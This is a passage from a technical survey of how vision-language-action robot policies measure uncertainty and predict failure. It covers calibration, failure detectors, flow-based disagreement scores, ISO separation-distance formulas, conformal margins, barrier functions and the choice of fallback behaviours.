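The new method helped GR00T N1.5 a lot and barely changed its success in these tasks when all cameras were working. For π0.5, the gain was mostly limited to the outside cameras. Comparisons with partial versions of the method on GR00T N1.5 show that the training itself mattered, especially when the camera loss came early. A VLA can therefore learn to act differently when it has less information, which is evidence that a simple kind of doubt can reach its actions.

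But the difference is in competence, and it doesn't show that the robot became more careful. When Jiang and colleagues removed a camera view from a training example, they kept the demonstrated movement as the correct answer, so the policy learned to guess what a demonstrator with a full view would have done. This is the drawer problem again, and the benchmark rewards the same guess. GR00T N1.5 with the new method still completed 17% of the pick-and-place tasks after losing all its cameras 60% of the way through. Those successes count in its favour however the blind arm behaved in the other 83%. A robot that stopped safely whenever it lost all vision would score zero in that condition.

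## How can uncertainty be measured inside a vision-language-action model?

A separate monitor could stop a VLA that keeps moving at full speed when it should hesitate, provided a signal inside the network reveals the problem. Researchers have looked for this signal in action-token probabilities, internal vectors, the velocities of flow-based action heads and the distance from the training data. Most of the resulting scores predict whether an attempt will fail, and most of the evidence comes from LIBERO.

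### Action-token probabilities

A token-based VLA already computes the probabilities of its action tokens, so a score based on them adds almost no computation. For OpenVLA, Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the seven tokens it chose:

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇) / 7

They calculated this kind of confidence before the first movement for OpenVLA and three other token-based VLAs (MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA), with 500 attempts in each of four groups of LIBERO tasks. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.05 to 0.38. The largest error was OpenVLA's on LIBERO-10, a group of ten long tasks that many of these studies use. OpenVLA succeeded in 53% of attempts there, so its average confidence must have been about 91% if it was overconfident throughout. In one group, UniVLA succeeded 97% of the time and still had an error of 0.16, which is possible only if it was mostly underconfident.

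Zollo and Zemel replaced each confidence estimate with the average for that model and task group. Most of the Brier scores changed little, so the confidence before the first movement contained little information about which attempts would fail.

Averaging a model's confidence over different wordings of the instruction improved calibration. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 versions of each instruction, and the mean confidence across them served as the confidence score, while the robot still followed the original instruction. OpenVLA's calibration error fell by 24% to 40% in the three groups of tasks tested. On tasks about spatial relations, it fell from 0.088 to 0.053, but the Brier score only improved from 0.150 to 0.145, so the method mainly corrected the general level of confidence. The method needs 20 extra passes through the network, which can run in parallel.

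Zollo and Zemel also tried Platt scaling, which uses past attempts to fit a curve, σ(αp + β), that converts confidence p into an estimated success rate. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between the seven dimensions of movement, so they fitted α and β separately for each. In some cases this reduced the error by almost 20% compared with a single curve.

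Confidence was more useful once the robot had started moving. OpenVLA's calibration error fell sharply until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or rose again. Average confidence also differed most between successful and failed attempts at about that point. A robot doesn't know in advance when it will be halfway through an attempt, but it could estimate its progress from the elapsed time or the state of the task.

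The late rise in error shows why confidence in the next movement isn't confidence in success. After a robot has knocked over a wine bottle, its chance of success may be close to zero, but it can still be confident about its next arm movement. A robot can also be uncertain about a movement that has no effect on the outcome. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that isn't holding anything. If the demonstrators opened and closed it at random on the way to the object, a well-trained policy will be uncertain about whether to open or close it.

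### Training confidence to predict failure

If token probabilities don't predict failure, one can train them to do so. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, adapted OpenVLA using pairs of observations from the same task, one from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt at about the same fraction of its length. The training loss for a pair is

[max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]²

where c⁺ is the confidence in the successful attempt and c⁻ the confidence in the failed one. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, the loss is 0.1² = 0.01. It reaches zero once the gap is at least 0.2.

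On 100 held-out starting situations from LIBERO-10, AUROC rose from 0.45 before adaptation to an average of 0.73 over three training runs. The score in each case was the confidence of the least confident of the seven tokens. An AUROC of 0.45 means that the original OpenVLA was slightly more confident in attempts that failed than in those that succeeded. Task success fell from 58% to an average of 55%, with 58, 54 and 53 successes in the three runs. The difference is small for 100 situations, but the adaptation changed the policy that moves the arm, so it could have made the movements worse.

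Godwin also trained a linear probe with 4,097 parameters on the internal vectors of the unchanged OpenVLA. The probe had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the adapted model when scored by the average confidence it was trained on. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.20, so the test doesn't establish which is better. On the 50 situations used for validation, the probe scored higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.63 for the adapted model. The probe seems the better default because it leaves the robot's movements unchanged.

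### Why averages hide short spikes

A robot can do 95% of a task smoothly and fail in the two seconds when it closes its gripper. In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured OpenVLA's uncertainty at each step by the entropy of its action tokens, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads across more tokens. Averaged over a whole attempt at a LIBERO-10 task, this entropy predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

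Suppose a failed attempt has 270 steps with an entropy of 0.5 and 30 steps with an entropy of 2.0, and a successful attempt has 300 steps at 0.7. The averages are 0.65 and 0.7, so the successful attempt looks riskier. A windowed maximum instead averages over every stretch of w consecutive steps and keeps the highest result:

S = max over t of (e_t + e_{t+1} + … + e_{t+w−1}) / w

where e_t is the entropy at step t. With w = 30, the failed attempt scores 2.0 and the successful one 0.7. The single highest value would be a poor substitute, because one harmless step at 3.0 would make the successful attempt look worse than the failed one. It would raise the windowed maximum only to 0.78. Tang and colleagues found that plain maxima did worse than the average on real attempts too.

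The table shows the AUROC on four groups of LIBERO tasks. The version in the third row gives extra weight to steps where the commanded movement reverses direction. The version in the last row also tunes the window and the weight of each dimension of movement on half of the attempts, and is tested on the other half.

| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the attempt | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
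| Windowed maximum | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Windowed maximum, reversals weighted | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Fully tuned | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The score takes almost no time to compute while the robot runs. Tuning takes about 50 attempts and less than five minutes on one graphics card. On LIBERO-10, the best windows lasted about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds.

Tang and colleagues interpret reversals as a sign of instability before failure. But the tuning gave reversals a weight of 0.95 in two of the groups and 0.05 in the other two, so they aren't a general warning sign. The length of the attempts may also exaggerate the gains. LIBERO ends an attempt as soon as it succeeds but lets a failed one continue until time runs out, so failed attempts contain more windows. This tends to raise their maximum uncertainty score even if the model was no more uncertain at any given moment. A fairer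 test would stop every attempt at the same point.

### Detectors that use internal vectors

Another approach is to train a small detector on the VLA's internal vectors, as Godwin did with the linear probe. *SAFE* (2025) describes one such detector that covers many tasks. In a two-dimensional map of π0-FAST's vectors, those from failing attempts at different tasks fell in the same region. In one attempt, the vectors started outside this region and entered it after the robot dropped a pot.

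SAFE takes the vector from the VLA's last layer, just before the network turns it into a movement. One version converts the vector at each step into a number between 0 and 1 and adds these up:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Here e is the internal vector and g is a network with one or two layers. Training raises the scores of failed attempts and lowers those of successful ones. This requires recordings of both, but nobody has to mark when a failure began. The method adds little computation while the robot runs, since the VLA has already computed the vectors.

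Conformal prediction uses successful attempts to set an alarm threshold that changes over time. A new successful attempt stays below this threshold from start to finish with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector catches or how often its alarms are right. If 80 of 100 attempts would succeed, a 10% limit allows about eight false alarms. If the detector also catches 12 of the 20 failures, only 12 of its 20 alarms are right. The threshold comes from tasks the detector was trained on, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to new tasks.

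On tasks absent from its training, this version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.78. The best of the simpler methods, which measured the distance to the nearest vectors from past attempts, averaged 0.74. In LIBERO-10, SAFE's AUROC was 0.73 for OpenVLA, 0.80 for π0-FAST and 0.73 for π0. In another simulator, it was 0.85 for π0. For π0 in LIBERO-10, the variation among ten sampled movements predicted failure slightly better than SAFE, with an AUROC of 0.75, but a robot would have to generate all ten movements at every decision.

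### Confidence as a value function

SAFE trains its scores on the final outcome, even for steps long before anything went wrong. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead treat confidence as a forecast that should be correct at every step. They show that, at each step, the forecast with the lowest expected Brier score is the probability of success given everything observed so far. In reinforcement learning, this probability is the policy's value function if success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0.

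This means that a standard way of learning value functions, temporal-difference learning, can also calibrate confidence. For an attempt with T steps and outcome y, the loss is

(f(h₁) − f(h₂))² + … + (f(h_{T−1}) − f(h_T))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

Training moves each forecast towards the next one, and only the last forecast towards the actual outcome.

Suppose 100 recorded attempts reached a firm grip on a glass, and 90 of them succeeded. Ten of the 100 had approached from the left, and by bad luck only seven of those succeeded. Training on final outcomes would give an approach from the left a 70% chance of success. Temporal-difference training would give it 90%, the value of the firm grip that followed, which is estimated from 100 attempts instead of ten. The 90% estimate is better as long as the side of approach makes no difference after the grip. If approaching from the left had weakened the grip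 in a way the detector couldn't observe, 70% might have been more accurate.

The table gives the AUROC on unseen tasks, averaged over 21 ways of dividing the tasks. The comparison cuts every attempt at a task to the length of the shortest one, so the longer duration of failed attempts doesn't raise the AUROC. All the trained detectors in the table use a recurrent network, which reads the steps in order.

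| Policy and setting | Average token probability | Internal vectors, trained on outcomes | Internal vectors, temporal-difference | Token probabilities, temporal-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| OpenVLA, real arm | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, simulation | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
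| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| π0, simulation | – | 0.65 | 0.83 | – |

Temporal-difference training greatly improved the ranking for π0 and for π0-FAST on a real arm, but slightly worsened it in three other cases. For OpenVLA on the real arm, the version of SAFE that adds up scores reached 0.83, higher than any detector in the table. Temporal-difference training improved Brier scores more consistently, lowering them on unseen tasks in five of the six settings when used with internal vectors. For π0-FAST on the real arm, the Brier score fell from 0.288 to 0.215. Half of those attempts failed, so a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the 0.288 of the detector trained on outcomes.

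The last column also shows that a detector that reads the whole sequence of token probabilities can often predict failure about as well as one that reads internal vectors, although the average of those probabilities is useless. This matters for commercial models that give users access only to their outputs.

### Flow-based models

Flow-based VLAs have no token probabilities to build a score on. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare two policies instead. They fine-tune the same base model twice on the same data in a different random order, and measure how far apart the two velocity fields are:

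D = ∫₀¹ s / (1 − s) · E‖v₁ − v₂‖² ds

Here s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement), v₁ and v₂ are the velocities the two policies compute at the same point, and E averages over points on the first policy's paths. The weight s / (1 − s) is 1 at the halfway point and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement counts more as s approaches 1. Under some regularity conditions, D equals a standard measure of how much the two policies' distributions over movements differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D can be computed without calculating the probability of any particular movement.

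If demonstrators passed a jug on both sides, both policies should learn both routes, and their velocities will agree. If no demonstration resembles the scene, each policy has to extrapolate, so they are more likely to differ. Velocity-field disagreement is therefore meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. It can still miss errors that the two policies share, and they may well share some if they start from the same base model.

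In LIBERO-10, tasks with more disagreement at the start had lower success rates. The rank correlation had a strength of 0.71 for SmolVLA, 0.53 for X-VLA and 0.44 for FastWAM, a larger model that also predicts future video. Römer and colleagues then used the score to detect failures in two simulators and on a real arm, with thresholds set from 10 to 20 successful attempts per task. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged as failures, was 72%, compared with 64% for the best existing method. The method correctly left 81% of the successes unflagged. If the 72% and 81% figures average over the same attempts, it detected only about 63% of the failures.

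The price is having to train and run another policy. On the real arm, balanced accuracy depended on how much computation the comparison used:

| Comparison | Balanced accuracy | Extra time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four policies | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two policies | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two policies, one sample at one point in the flow | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One policy and a copy with slightly altered weights | 0.68 | 29 ms |

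The altered copy needs no second round of training and loses only two percentage points compared with the cheapest version that uses two policies.

#### One model and no copies

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, measure how much a single policy's path from noise to movement bends. This measure, which they call denoising acceleration, needs no extra training or samples. They report that it identifies failing attempts well before they end and matches or beats methods that need much more computation. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) also finds a useful uncertainty signal in the vector field of one pretrained VLA.

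Bending might indicate uncertainty, but it might also mislead when there is more than one good movement. If only one movement is correct, the ideal path towards it is straight. Now suppose the movement is a single number and the demonstrations are split evenly between −1 and 1, for passing the jug on the left or the right. A path that starts from noise of 0.2 first heads towards their average, 0, but ends at 1, so it has to turn around. It bends because there are two good movements, even if the robot is certain about everything on the table. Bending should therefore respond to any ambiguity about the movement, whereas disagreement between two policies should respond mainly to missing knowledge.

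#### Distance from the training data

Keller and colleagues also use a single policy, but they measure how far a scene is from the scenes in its training demonstrations. Their kernel-variance score is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

where z is the policy's internal vector for the current scene, Z is the set of vectors for the training scenes, and K holds the similarities between those training scenes. Similarity falls with distance according to k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly it falls, and λ is a small constant. With a single training scene, the formula reduces to 1 − k² / (1 + λ). An identical scene then gets a score close to 0, a scene with a similarity of 0.5 gets about 0.75, and a very different one gets nearly 1.

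Fitting the score requires no examples of failure, no second policy and no change to the robot's movements. Keller and colleagues tested two versions on SmolVLA in LIBERO-10. The backbone version uses vectors from the vision-language part of the network, and the action version uses vectors from the action head. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes with the backbone version, 8.9 minutes with the action version and 38.8 minutes with velocity-field disagreement. When the team repeatedly fine-tuned the policy, the backbone version cut the extra preparation in each round from about 44 minutes to one.

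They then used the scores to decide which situations to hand over to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper. The stronger policy succeeded in 78% to 81% of attempts. The original policy succeeded in 24% at first, when its training covered only three of the ten tasks, and in 47% to 53% after ten rounds of further training. On a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (choosing with perfect hindsight), the action version scored 0.51, the backbone version 0.50 and velocity-field disagreement 0.48. These differences are too small to show which method is best.

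### What LIBERO-10 mostly rewards

Keller and colleagues ranked situations by how many training demonstrations each task had, without considering the scene, and this far simpler score did just as well, at 0.52. Before the further training, the policy almost always failed at the seven tasks that had no demonstrations and succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts at the other three, so a score could do very well just by separating these two groups.

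The gains nearly disappeared when the choice was among situations within the same task. After ten rounds, the action version scored 0.11, velocity-field disagreement 0.07 and the backbone version 0.05. The AUROC for failures within a task was at most 0.61. This is partly because LIBERO-10 varies little within a task. Only 20% to 25% of the variation in outcomes came from repeatable differences between situations in the same task, while 44% came from chance differences between attempts from the same start. No score calculated before the robot moves could predict those chance differences.

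The same problem affects other results from LIBERO-10. In Tang and colleagues' runs, OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 22% for putting two coffee pots on a stove to 80% for putting cream cheese and butter in a basket. Ranking all 500 attempts only by their task's success rate would give an AUROC of 0.69. The plain windowed maximum has nearly the same AUROC, 0.70, and Godwin's 0.73, from separate OpenVLA runs on the same tasks, isn't much higher. These methods may do more than recognise hard tasks, but we can't tell from a single AUROC over all ten tasks. Tests on unseen tasks are less prone to this problem, because a detector can't have memorised how hard those tasks are.

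Keller and colleagues therefore created differences within tasks by changing the images, the instruction or the scene. A new supervisor trained on the same kinds of change succeeded in 71% of the altered situations, compared with 58% for the original policy. The within-task scores rose to 0.46 for the action version and 0.40 for both the backbone version and velocity-field disagreement. So the scores can be used to identify situations worth handing to the supervisor when the situations differ in ways that matter and the supervisor can cope with them. For example, when the wrist camera went black, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of attempts and the original policy in none.

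### Failure scores don't identify what is unclear

Even a perfect failure score would give a robot little basis for choosing what to do, because it doesn't identify the cause of the uncertainty. A robot with a score of 0.8 may have miscounted the glasses, misjudged the distance to one, picked the wrong one or gripped the right one badly. It might need to look again from the side if it miscounted, or ask a question if the request was unclear.

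Keller and colleagues narrow this down by fitting separate kernel-variance scores to the outside camera, the wrist camera, the instruction and the robot's joint and position readings. The table gives the AUROC of some of these scores for distinguishing an altered starting situation from a normal one. The last column is the action version, which covers all the inputs together.

| Change | Outside camera | Wrist camera | Instruction | All inputs |
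|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light reduced to 40% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Another object placed next to the target | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Target moved by 10 cm | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Target 75% hidden from the outside camera | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| One typing error in the instruction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instruction from another task, its objects absent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

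The separate scores can show which input is unusual, which might prompt someone to check a camera or reword a request. But they don't show which fact about the scene is in doubt, because dim light, an extra object and a displaced target all raise both cameras' scores. The scores also respond to unfamiliar inputs that may be harmless, such as a single typo in a word that doesn't name an object.

The last row is more encouraging. The instruction and the scene were each familiar, so the separate scores stayed at chance, but the combined score detected the mismatch perfectly. SmolVLA's internal vectors therefore reflected that the request didn't fit the scene. Wulff and Cangelosi found little sign of this in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, but they changed only the nouns in the instruction, while Keller and colleagues changed the whole instruction. A monitor may be able to catch some impossible requests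 that the policy would try to carry out.

Of the changes in the table, hiding most of the target was the hardest to detect, and it most resembles the uncertainty a robot faces at a crowded tabletop. Handing over control didn't help either, because the supervisor's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original policy's when the target was partly hidden.

A familiar picture can still be ambiguous. If many training demonstrations included two tumblers in line with the camera, that scene would be close to the training data and its kernel variance would be low. Two policies trained on those demonstrations would probably also agree on the movement. Neither score would show that the robot couldn't tell whether there was one tumbler or two.

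## When should a robot slow down, keep its distance or stop?

Industrial robots that work near people already follow a rule that explicitly accounts for perceptual uncertainty. The robot has to slow down or stop before a person gets closer than a set distance, called the protective separation distance. This distance includes an allowance for the maximum error in the sensors' estimate of where the person is.

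The rule comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

where

- S_h is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake
- S_s is how far it moves while braking
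- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or foot can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it
- Z_d is the uncertainty about the person's position
- Z_r is the uncertainty about the robot's own position

Most of the specification's requirements are now in a full standard, the second edition of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025). Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the distance formulas moved to its Annex L. That annex is normative, so a company that uses this kind of monitoring has to follow it to comply with the standard. But the standard only covers workplaces that keep the public out, and its companion, ISO 10218-1, excludes household products and service robots that deal with the public. Neither applies to a robot clearing a family's dinner table, though its designer could still use the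 formulas.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption when nobody measures the person's speed. The robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and needs another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The intrusion distance is 0.2 metres and the two position uncertainties add up to 0.1 metres. Then

S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8

S_r = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1

S_p = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.4 metres

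If position uncertainty rises to 0.5 metres, the distance rises to 1.8 metres. Slow perception can matter more than inaccurate perception, because both the person and the robot keep moving while the robot reacts. Each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres, so a network that takes half a second longer to process a picture adds 1.3 metres.

These values can also change after installation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the required distance rises from 1.90 to about 2.86 metres in operation, with sensing uncertainty accounting for only 0.10 metres.

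The robot can slow down gradually as a person approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the inner field. Between the two boundaries, its speed increases linearly with the person's distance, from zero at the inner boundary to normal at the outer one. If the boundaries are at 1.4 and 2.4 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.9 metres away. If both boundaries are moved out by 0.4 metres to allow for worse perception, it runs at a tenth of normal speed with the person at the same distance.

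### Putting a neural network into the formula

Designers choose very different values for the uncertainty terms. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 2 centimetres each for the person and the robot in a small workspace. For laser scanners, *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats the robot's position error of about 0.1 millimetres as negligible and attributes the uncertainty about the person to coarse resolution and errors in aligning scans.

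Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured the uncertainty of learned perception on real hardware. Their robot arm tightened screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. A colour-and-depth camera and one of four neural networks located the person, and motion-capture markers on the person's body provided the true positions. The best network, which outlines separate body parts, had depth errors below 15 centimetres within 4 metres of the camera. At 6 metres, the error for some body parts was more than half a metre.

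When the person came too close, the arm slowed to a speed at which a collision would stay within the permitted force and pressure. Because the arm didn't need to stop, Bricher and Müller left the stopping distance out of the formula. With the best network, the arm finished its work more than 15% faster than with a standard laser scanner. The test involved one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller don't present the system as ready for certification.

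Their error bound, the average offset plus one standard deviation, is also rather generous to the networks. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in six would exceed it. More importantly, one of the networks didn't find the person at all in some poses. A larger Z_d can't help then, because there is no estimated position to put a margin around, and the formula has no term for uncertainty about whether anyone is there.

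A robot may also be unsure whether an approaching object is a person. Himmelsbach and colleagues wanted robots to keep working at speed when a driverless cart approaches, so they propose multiplying S_h by 1 for a person and 0 for a machine. Alternatively, they suggest multiplying it by the probability that the object is a person. In the worked example, a 10% chance of a person would then reduce S_h from 0.8 to 0.08 metres and the total distance from 1.4 to 0.68 metres. That is far too short for a person and slightly longer than necessary for a cart. The robot should keep the full distance until it can rule out a person with enough confidence.

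Himmelsbach and colleagues tested the yes-or-no version with thermal cameras. With the wide-angle camera, a person more than about 2 metres away gave readings similar to those from a room without people, so the system could mistake that person for a machine and drop S_h.

### Three ways to plan around perception errors

A robot reaching between glasses needs a margin around each one. The simplest method is to enlarge every obstacle by a calibrated error bound. The hand's position p then has to satisfy

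‖p − ô‖ ≥ r + q

where ô is the estimated centre of the glass, r its radius and q a conformal threshold from past errors. With a radius of 4 centimetres and a threshold of 1.6 centimetres, the hand stays at least 5.6 centimetres from the estimated centre. This assumes that new errors resemble the old ones and that the detector has found the glass. If the threshold covers 90% of individual glasses and the errors are independent, it covers all ten glasses on a table only 35% of the time. Calibrating on the largest error in each past scene fixes this, but requires a bigger margin.

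A planner can instead limit the probability of a collision and calculate the margin from the robot's current belief. If the error towards the glass has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a 1% limit requires a margin of 2.33 centimetres. The margin shrinks as the robot's view improves. To keep the total probability of a collision below 1% over a movement with 50 steps, a planner can allow 0.02% per step, which requires a margin of 3.54 centimetres.

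This method assumes that the belief is accurate, especially about rare large errors. If the standard deviation is really 2 centimetres, the margin of 2.33 centimetres allows a 12% chance of collision at a single step. An overconfident perception system therefore causes the planner to exceed its collision risk limit many times over while appearing to stay within it.

The remaining method, a control barrier function, limits how quickly the robot may approach danger. It uses a function h(x) that is zero or positive in every safe state x, and requires

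dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose h is the robot's distance from a boundary it must not cross, and α is 1 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 1 metre away, and at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 10 centimetres away. The limit falls to zero at the boundary, so the robot never crosses it.

The robot only has an estimate x̂ of the state, however. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the condition to allow for this. For the same simple choice of α, it becomes

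dh/dt − ε(a + b‖u‖) ≥ −αh

with dh/dt and h both calculated at x̂. Here ε is the largest possible error in the estimate and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. The constants a and b reflect how much an error in the state can change the other terms. In the example, a is 1 and b is 0. If the estimated distance is 1 metre and ε is 0.2 metres, the speed limit falls to 0.8 m/s, just as if the obstacle were 20 centimetres larger. When the effect of a command depends on the state, b is above zero and larger commands need more margin.

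Dean and colleagues prove that a controller that meets this condition keeps the robot in the safe set, and they demonstrate it on a simulated Segway. The proof needs an error bound that always holds. It also assumes that each measurement corresponds to only one possible state, which is false for a camera that can't distinguish one tumbler from two in a line. If ε is large, there may be no command that meets the condition. Designers often then let the controller violate the condition at a penalty, but the guarantee no longer holds.

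### Why guarantees weaken once the robot acts

A robot's movements determine what its camera sees, so a new planner can change the errors that the calibration was supposed to describe. Suppose nine in ten calibration pictures show objects from the front, and an error bound covers 97% of those objects but only 27% of objects seen from an angle, which gives 90% coverage overall. The planner then enlarges the obstacles by this bound and chooses a wider route, from which the robot sees half the objects at an angle. Coverage falls to 62%, although the perception network hasn't changed.

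Choosing the safest-looking option creates a subtler problem. Suppose a robot can drive through any of ten equally wide gaps, and each has a 10% chance that the robot overestimates its width by more than the calibrated margin. The robot picks the gap that looks widest, which is the one with the largest overestimate. If the errors are independent, the chance that this error exceeds the margin is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

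The bound is still right for 90% of gaps, but the planner has selected one where it is likely to be wrong.

Errors in successive pictures are also related. If someone knocks the camera, the next thousand distance estimates may all be off in the same direction. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, point out that conformal coverage isn't guaranteed when errors are related over time in this way or when the conditions of use change. They therefore call their alarm threshold a calibration rule and make no safety guarantee.

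One fix is to treat each environment as a single case. For each of 99 rooms, the designer finds the largest error from any position the robot could reach, then uses the 90th smallest of those 99 errors as the threshold. In a new room of the same kind, there is at least a 90% chance that errors stay within the threshold at every position the robot could reach, whichever route the planner chooses. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) uses calibration across environments to give safety assurances for navigation with learned perception, including on a four-legged robot indoors. However, the robot must keep larger margins, the designer must measure 99 rooms, and moving people are harder to cover than furniture.

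A robot can also adjust its bound as it works. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a method that widens the bound after each error outside it and narrows it slightly after each error inside it. For a 90% target, an error outside the bound has nine times the effect of one inside, so the adjustments balance when one error in ten falls outside. This keeps the long-run share of errors inside the bound near 90%, even if conditions change. But several errors in a row may fall outside the bound just after a change, when a collision may be most likely. The robot also has to find out afterwards whether each error was within the bound.

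### Using these methods with a VLA

A VLA outputs a movement without an obstacle map or an error bound, so a designer must add a separate perception system to use these methods. That system can check each movement the VLA proposes and reduce or redirect it if it would bring the robot too close to something. It can also run much faster than the VLA, which matters when every tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres.

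A robot can also monitor the VLA itself and switch to a fallback when a failure seems likely. Mahato and Ren tested the monitoring part on OpenVLA with five LIBERO-10 tasks. Covering part of the picture with a black rectangle reduced successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 attempts. Within the failed attempts, a linear probe on one layer distinguished the steps shortly before failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. When they shifted the picture instead, the same probe scored 0.689. The test attempts repeated the tasks, starting positions and random seed from the probe's training, so even the higher figure doesn't show that the probe would work on new attempts.

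The probe also raised alarms often. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from attempts with undamaged pictures, yet the probe averaged 3.32 alarms per attempt on those same pictures. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails even with a clear view. But pausing three times in every task will slow a robot down, and calling a person each time will be a nuisance.

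Few VLA experiments test both the warning and how the robot responds to it. ActFovea is an exception, as it stopped π0 soon after its cameras froze, but frozen pictures are much easier to recognise than a glass hidden behind a jug. Mahato and Ren also cite a 2025 filter by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy that combines a learned model of how a scene will change with a conformal threshold to steer robots away from unfamiliar hazards.

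### Choosing a fallback

For a fixed arm, stopping is usually a good fallback. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, programmed a ceiling-mounted arm to brake as hard as possible whenever its controller can't find a safe command. In other situations, an immediate stop creates a new danger:

| Situation | Danger of stopping at once | Possible fallback |
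|---|---|---|
| Car in a traffic lane | Vehicles behind may hit it | Slow down, warn others and leave the lane if the way is clear |
| Arm carrying a pan of hot oil | The oil may spill | Level the pan and set it down slowly |
| Surgical robot with an instrument in tissue | The patient may move against a rigid instrument | Limit the force and let the surgeon take over |
| Humanoid in mid-stride | It may fall on someone | Finish the step, then stand still |

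*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) shows how a humanoid's stopping time affects the separation distance. The stopping time depends on the robot's balancing policy and on where it is in its stride, so designers have to use the longest time they have measured. If that time is 1 second longer than a robot arm's, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s needs at least 1.6 metres more space. The paper gives such a distance as a worst-case figure and doesn't claim certification for the complete robot.

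Machine designers distinguish three kinds of stop: cutting the power immediately, braking before cutting it, and braking while leaving it on. If a robot is carrying a pan, cutting the power might make its gripper drop the pan, whereas leaving the power on lets the robot hold the pan level until someone arrives.

A fallback that involves movement needs perception, which may be the part that has failed. Yang and colleagues mention a robotaxi that misclassified its situation after a collision and pulled over when it should have stayed still. Ideally, a fallback depends as little as possible on whatever the robot is uncertain about. A robot that can no longer see the table clearly could lower the pan over a spot it measured earlier and use force sensors to detect contact. Before it picks up the pan, it has to check that there is somewhere to put it down.

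### When caution makes things worse

Caution can make a robot nearly useless. Parma and colleagues compared the standard separation rule with a barrier function in a 15,000-second simulation that used recorded human movements. The standard rule assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. Under this rule, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. The arm completed 994 laps with a controller that used the person's measured acceleration and could leave the planned path.

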